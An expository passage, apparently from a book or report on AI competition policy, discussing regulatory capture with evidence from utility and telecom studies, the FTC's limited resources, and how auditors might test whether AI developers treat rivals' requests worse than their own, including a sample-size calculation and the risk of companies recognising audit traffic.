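A regulator can also lose its independence to the industry it oversees. Economists call this regulatory capture, and George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explained how it can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule lets a utility collect an extra $10 a year from each of 10 million households. The utility gains $100 million a year, so it will pay lawyers and experts to defend the rule. Few households will go to a hearing to save $10. Officials therefore hear mostly from the utility and rely on its data, and they may also hope to work in the industry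 later.

The evidence from utilities is mixed. *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (Stigler and Friedland, 1962) compared American states with and without electricity regulation in the early twentieth century and found no clear effect on prices. *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (Jarrell, 1978) found that the first states to regulate had unusually low prices and profits beforehand, and that both rose afterwards. This suggests that regulation protected utilities from competition.

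De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, studied the prices that state regulators set for access to local telephone networks. Regulators tended to set prices that favoured the network owners where the owners gave more to political campaigns relative to their new competitors. This doesn't prove that the donations caused the decisions, since companies may give more where officials already favour them.

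Regulators also act against utilities. In the 1980s many American commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars the companies had spent on nuclear plants. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, found lower household electricity prices in states that elect their utility commissioners than in states where politicians appoint them. This finding supports the argument for accountability, but it concerns officials whom voters choose for that one job. The study also measures prices, and a commissioner who keeps bills low before an election may neglect maintenance.

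FirstEnergy's payments to Ohio officials were crimes that prosecutors could punish. Ordinary regulatory capture is harder to detect, because an official who has learned about an industry mainly from its leading companies may sincerely share their view of it. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to it, since only a few companies have built frontier models and most people who understand those models have worked for those companies.

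### What regulators can observe

The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024, who handled fraud and privacy as well as antitrust. Its annual budget of roughly $425 million was about 2 percent of the value of Nvidia's deal with Groq. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth over $100 million in 2025. An agency can hire outside experts for a case, but many of them also work for the companies it might investigate.

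Regulators also need information that only the companies have. The FTC's study of AI partnerships took a year, even though the agency could order the companies to answer its questions. EU and British law give regulators more direct access to the systems. Under the DMA, the European Commission can require a gatekeeper to provide and explain its data and algorithms. The CMA can make a company with strategic market status run a test or change its usual practice to show what happens.

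Some service duties are easy to check. Suppose a developer rejects 2 percent of requests from its own application and 2.3 percent of a rival's, a difference of 15 percent. The number of test requests that an auditor would need to send by each route is about:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 37,000

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, 0.02 and 0.023. Using 7.85 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. At one cent a request, both sets of tests would cost about $740, so even a small agency could repeat them every week.

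The developer might recognise the auditor's requests and treat them better than a real customer's. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and regulators did not expose the scheme until 2015. Auditors could reduce this risk by sending tests through ordinary customers' accounts and comparing the results with the developer's records.

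The quality of a model's answers is harder to measure than delays or rejections, because two good answers to the same question can differ. Auditors could use tasks with clear results, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests, but they would learn little about the quality of the model's advice on law or business strategy.

A regulator cannot see from outside how a company uses its models and chips internally. To learn whether a developer had reserved its best model for its own research, or how a cloud provider had divided its chips, inspectors would need records of which models ran, on how many chips and for whom. They would also need enough technical knowledge to notice when records were missing.

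Microsoft's 2002 settlement shows how hard such supervision can be even with good access. It created a committee of three technical experts who could examine Microsoft's source code, and it required Microsoft to document how Windows communicated with servers so that rivals could make compatible products. The documentation was so late and incomplete that the court extended the end date for parts of the settlement from 2007 to 2011. Windows changed every few years during that time, whereas AI developers may replace a model several times a year.
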